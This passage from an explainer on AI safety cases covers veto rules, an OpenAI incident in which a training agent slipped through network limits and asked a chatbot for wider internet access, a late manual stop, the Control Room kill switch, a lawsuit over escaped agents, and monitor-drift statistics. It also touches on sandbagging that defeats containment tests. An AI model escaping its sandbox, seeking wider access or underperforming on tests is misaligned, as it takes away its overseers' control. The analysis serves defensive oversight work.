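Residual doubts also add up. If a case contains ten, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to disaster, the overall chance is nearly 10%. The decision-maker therefore needs to see the whole list, even if the person who accepted each doubt had a good reason.

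### Who can refuse

The person who wants the project to go ahead shouldn't be the only one who can stop it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run and that each have a veto. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the reviewers would include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

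thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power doesn't sit at one level of management. This is a good suggestion because managers at the same level often read the same summary and face the same deadline. If three reviewers would each refuse an unsafe project half the time and they judge independently, at least one will refuse it 87.5% of the time. If they all rely on one misleading briefing, the figure could be close to 50%.

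More vetoes also cause more delay. Three independent reviewers who each wrongly refuse one sound project in ten would together block about 27% of sound projects. Larkfield reduces the delay by requiring anyone who refuses to name the missing evidence, so the team knows what to bring back.

At Larkfield, the head of safety and the head of engineering must both approve the case. Any engineer who worked on the evidence can file an objection, and the agent doesn't start until both heads have answered it in writing. Only the board can overrule a refusal, and it records its reasons in the case. The on-call responder can still stop a run without asking anybody.

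Under OpenAI's proposal, staff would also write dissents as pre-mortems, imagining that the run has gone badly and explaining why. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it could also encourage them to play down an incident. A company can partly avoid this by judging managers on how they handled an incident rather than on whether one occurred.

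### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI already had a safety case for a training run in which an agent reached the live internet on 20 September. The agent was using an offline copy of the web to try to identify the author of a blog post. After its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Most were about the task, but in four the agent asked for ways to get wider access to the web, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

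OpenAI named two assumptions in its case. It had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which was false. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, and the monitor did raise an alert within 15 minutes.

But detection was useful only if somebody or something then stopped the run. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. This caused confusion about whether it should have stopped, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The agent may therefore have had its route to the internet for nearly three hours. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity behind a serious security alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule covered this run, staff stopped it about two hours late.

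The monitor worked, but the response failed. A reviewer who traced the run from the agent's first action to the end would have listed the automatic stop as a separate dependency and asked when anyone had last tested it.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocks at two network layers that it describes as independent. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. IT之家 reports that the halt lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

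### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In its proposal, published during the halt, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The technical guidelines have three parts, which The Indian Express describes as alignment training, containment and monitoring.

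| Part | What it is for | Practices that help to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The model learns to do tasks in the intended way, without cheating | People and AI agents review the training data. Staff test the model's alignment, measure how often it recognises tests and set thresholds for blocking progress |
| Containment | The model can't leave its sandbox or the research network | Versions of the model from the current run try to break out. Testers also attack every service the model could touch, such as the stored copy of the web |
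| Monitoring | Staff learn of misaligned actions in time to stop them | A live monitor with high recall alerts a person and can pause the run. Records that nobody can alter let investigators check what happened |

The containment tests would address the weakness in OpenAI's sandbox tests before July by including the model that the sandbox has to contain. Including it could be dangerous if the sandbox fails, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis first. If the model was sandbagging, a clean result would be weak evidence that the sandbox works.

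The monitoring guidelines set a demanding goal and call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. But a developer would still have to measure its monitor's recall and its staff's response, as Larkfield did.

Another guideline deals with harm that continues after a run ends. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the developer should be able to find everywhere its output was used, including training data it generated and grades it assigned. Otherwise the developer could shut the model down but keep training its successor on that output.

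The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, which leaves a large gap. It doesn't apply when employees use a model for their work or when customers get access to it. Larkfield's whole case is about internal use by employees, so the guidelines wouldn't cover it.

thezvi has two further criticisms. The proposal relies on listing the remaining risks, and a developer can't list a risk that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. thezvi considers the proposal far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of it would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

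### What OpenAI says it does, and what others have confirmed

On 18 November, OpenAI said that a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by the company's own employees, and another before release to the public. During training, OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on limits built into the surrounding system. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their environment or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from.

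The account is less clear about who decides. OpenAI says its judgements "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, and overseen by a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but it doesn't specify which judgements must go to the group. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group could only make recommendations, which the company's leadership could reject. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

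OpenAI has also built Control Room, a central stop control described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an ID. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that ID is still authorised. A person or a monitor can stop the job by withdrawing the authorisation, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. Every research job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

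This should help with the failure in September, because the job's own code no longer has to carry out the stop. If the monitor had sent the instruction as soon as it raised the alert, the agent would have lost access to the model about 16 minutes after it got out.

The 35 seconds begin only when the instruction arrives, so they don't include the time the monitor takes to notice a problem or a person takes to decide. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that the underlying job may keep running without new output from the model. A reviewer should therefore check whether a program the agent started earlier would keep running too. The reviewer would also want an independent count of jobs, to find any that bypass Control Room. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly looks for such jobs itself.

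Most of the evidence for these practices comes from the company.

| What OpenAI says | What stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Its models can't reach the live internet during training | OpenAI's own tests |
| A model needs a safety review to advance | OpenAI's statement. The public can see only the outcome, such as the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Control Room cuts off a job within 35 seconds | OpenAI's statement, with no independent results and no figures on how often staff have used it |
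| Every agentic research job has an approved safety case | OpenAI's statement |
| It monitors all internal deployments that use tools | OpenAI's statement. METR and Redwood Research examined the system as it stood in July and found flaws |

By the dependency register's grades, OpenAI has asserted or tested these safeguards itself, and outsiders have not yet tested them. That may change, since four outside evaluators have agreed to examine parts of the system. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, they can publish important information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which at least tells readers where evidence is missing.

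### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputes OpenAI's earlier assurances. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. His office says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

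The suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's unfair competition law. It alleges that the company told the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and accuses it of answering subpoenas with little more than public information. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

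OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He said it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

Lawsuits like this could affect how developers write safety cases. A company's lawyers may advise against keeping a list of residual doubts because it shows what the company knew. But the suit accuses OpenAI of going ahead without adequate safeguards despite knowing the danger, and a vaguer document would not rebut that accusation. A developer that kept a dated record of each doubt, its reasons for accepting the doubt and the limits it imposed would have evidence to show a court, if the reasons were good.

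### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers organise these decisions differently. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, a comparison of their policies, describes Anthropic's as especially directed at the public, because of its risk reports and its commentary on outside reviews, and OpenAI's as more focused on thresholds and safeguards. Google DeepMind starts with tests meant to give early warning of a dangerous ability. It then assesses the risk before and after its safeguards and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It uses safety cases when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, its term for an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards.

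The table adds details about internal approval from *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, which describes the policies as they stood in 2025. The companies may have changed them since.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | A safety case for agentic research jobs, and a review at each stage | A risk report | A safety case at a Critical Capability Level |
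| Who reviews it inside | The Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides and a board committee oversees | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (2025) | Internal safety and compliance councils review the response plan (2025) |
| Checks by outsiders | Four evaluators began work in November | METR has reviewed several reports, some with confidential evidence | Six outsiders reviewed the 2025 case with little contact |

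OpenAI's approach is tied most closely to particular pieces of work, so in principle the company can stop one training run without waiting for a company-wide assessment. Outsiders have had the most opportunity to check Anthropic's approach, because Anthropic publishes its argument and has given METR evidence behind it. But a risk report describes a company's models around the time of writing. Anthropic published reports in February and August 2026, so a reader in July would have had to work out how much of the February report still applied.

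Google DeepMind's threshold ensures that the most capable models get the most attention. But any such threshold can miss risk that rises without a gain in ability, such as when a model gets access to a company's entire codebase. The policies also state only what each company intends to do, so comparing them doesn't show which company makes better decisions.

### When a safety case expires

A safety case can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Larkfield's expires on 28 February, but any of the events below makes the claims it affects expire sooner.

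| Event | Why the old evidence may no longer apply | What Larkfield repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | It may defeat safeguards that held against the old one, or be harder to monitor | The staged incidents and the planted changes, using the new model |
| New tools or access | The agent has new routes to harm | The tracing of routes, and the $4 million estimate |
| A changed monitor | The measured recall belongs to the old version | The staged incidents, and the test of how staff handle alerts |
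| An incident | At least one assumption was false | Every test that relied on the same assumption |
| A near miss | The same assumption may be false, though luck or another safeguard prevented harm | The test of whichever safeguard failed |

The first event requires a definition of "stronger". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable in use without passing the threshold. Larkfield avoids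 the problem by retesting after every change of model, which is practical for a company with one agent but expensive for one that trains new versions every day.

Near misses are also hard to define. Before the agent in OpenAI's September incident found a way out, it tried to contact the chatbot directly, and the company's network blocked it. Under thezvi's rule, the blocked attempt would have counted as an incident, and staff might have stopped the run before the next attempt succeeded. But the agent had also sent failed requests to ordinary search engines, and a developer that paused for every blocked request might never finish a run. Larkfield therefore counts blocked requests and investigates when one session makes more than five, or when any blocked request was aimed at a system the agent had no reason to contact for its task.

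People outside a developer may not know that its safety case has expired. AI companies have often taken weeks or months to disclose escapes by their agents, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. A developer that has published a safety case should mark it as suspended as soon as an incident contradicts it, even if the details have to wait.

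### Dynamic safety cases

Reviewing the whole case after every change would take too long, so developers need a way to notice which claims may no longer hold. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, adapted partly from work on self-driving cars. Whoever writes the case links its claims to safety performance indicators, measurements the company keeps taking while the system is in use. When an indicator passes its limit, software marks the claim and everything that depends on it for review.

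Larkfield can build one from the sample of tasks its monitor did not flag. Each month it now runs a stronger check on a random 20% of those tasks, which has found an average of 16 cases a month in which the agent exceeded its permissions. Larkfield wants to know if the monitor starts to miss more of these cases, but the count will vary by chance even when nothing has changed.

If the cases arise independently, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a known average. With an average of 16, the probability of finding 25 or more is about 2%. Larkfield sets its limit at 25, so it can expect a false alarm about once every four years.

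The limit also has to be low enough to detect a real change. If the monitor missed twice as many cases, the average in the sample would be 32, and the count would reach the limit of 25 in about 91% of months. With the old 5% sample, the average before any change would be only four. A limit of nine would then give the same rate of false alarms, but the count would reach it in only 41% of months if the misses doubled.

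| Sample | Normal average | Limit | False alarm in a month | Chance of detecting a doubling in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 9 | 2% | 41% |
| 20% | 16 | 25 | 2% | 91% |

When the count reaches 25, the software marks the monitor's recall as unsupported and suspends the agent's permission to submit code the same day. The head of safety then has five working days to find the cause. If the count rose only because the agent did twice as much work that month, the number of missed cases per task hasn't changed and the agent can resume. If the monitor has become worse, Larkfield has to repair it and repeat the staged incidents before the agent can resume.

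A sharp fall needs investigation too, because the agent's reasoning may no longer contain enough information for the stronger check to work. Chance alone would also produce a count of eight or fewer in about 2% of months, so Larkfield makes that a second limit. When the count falls that low, an engineer tests the stronger check on 50 staged violations before anyone reports an improvement.
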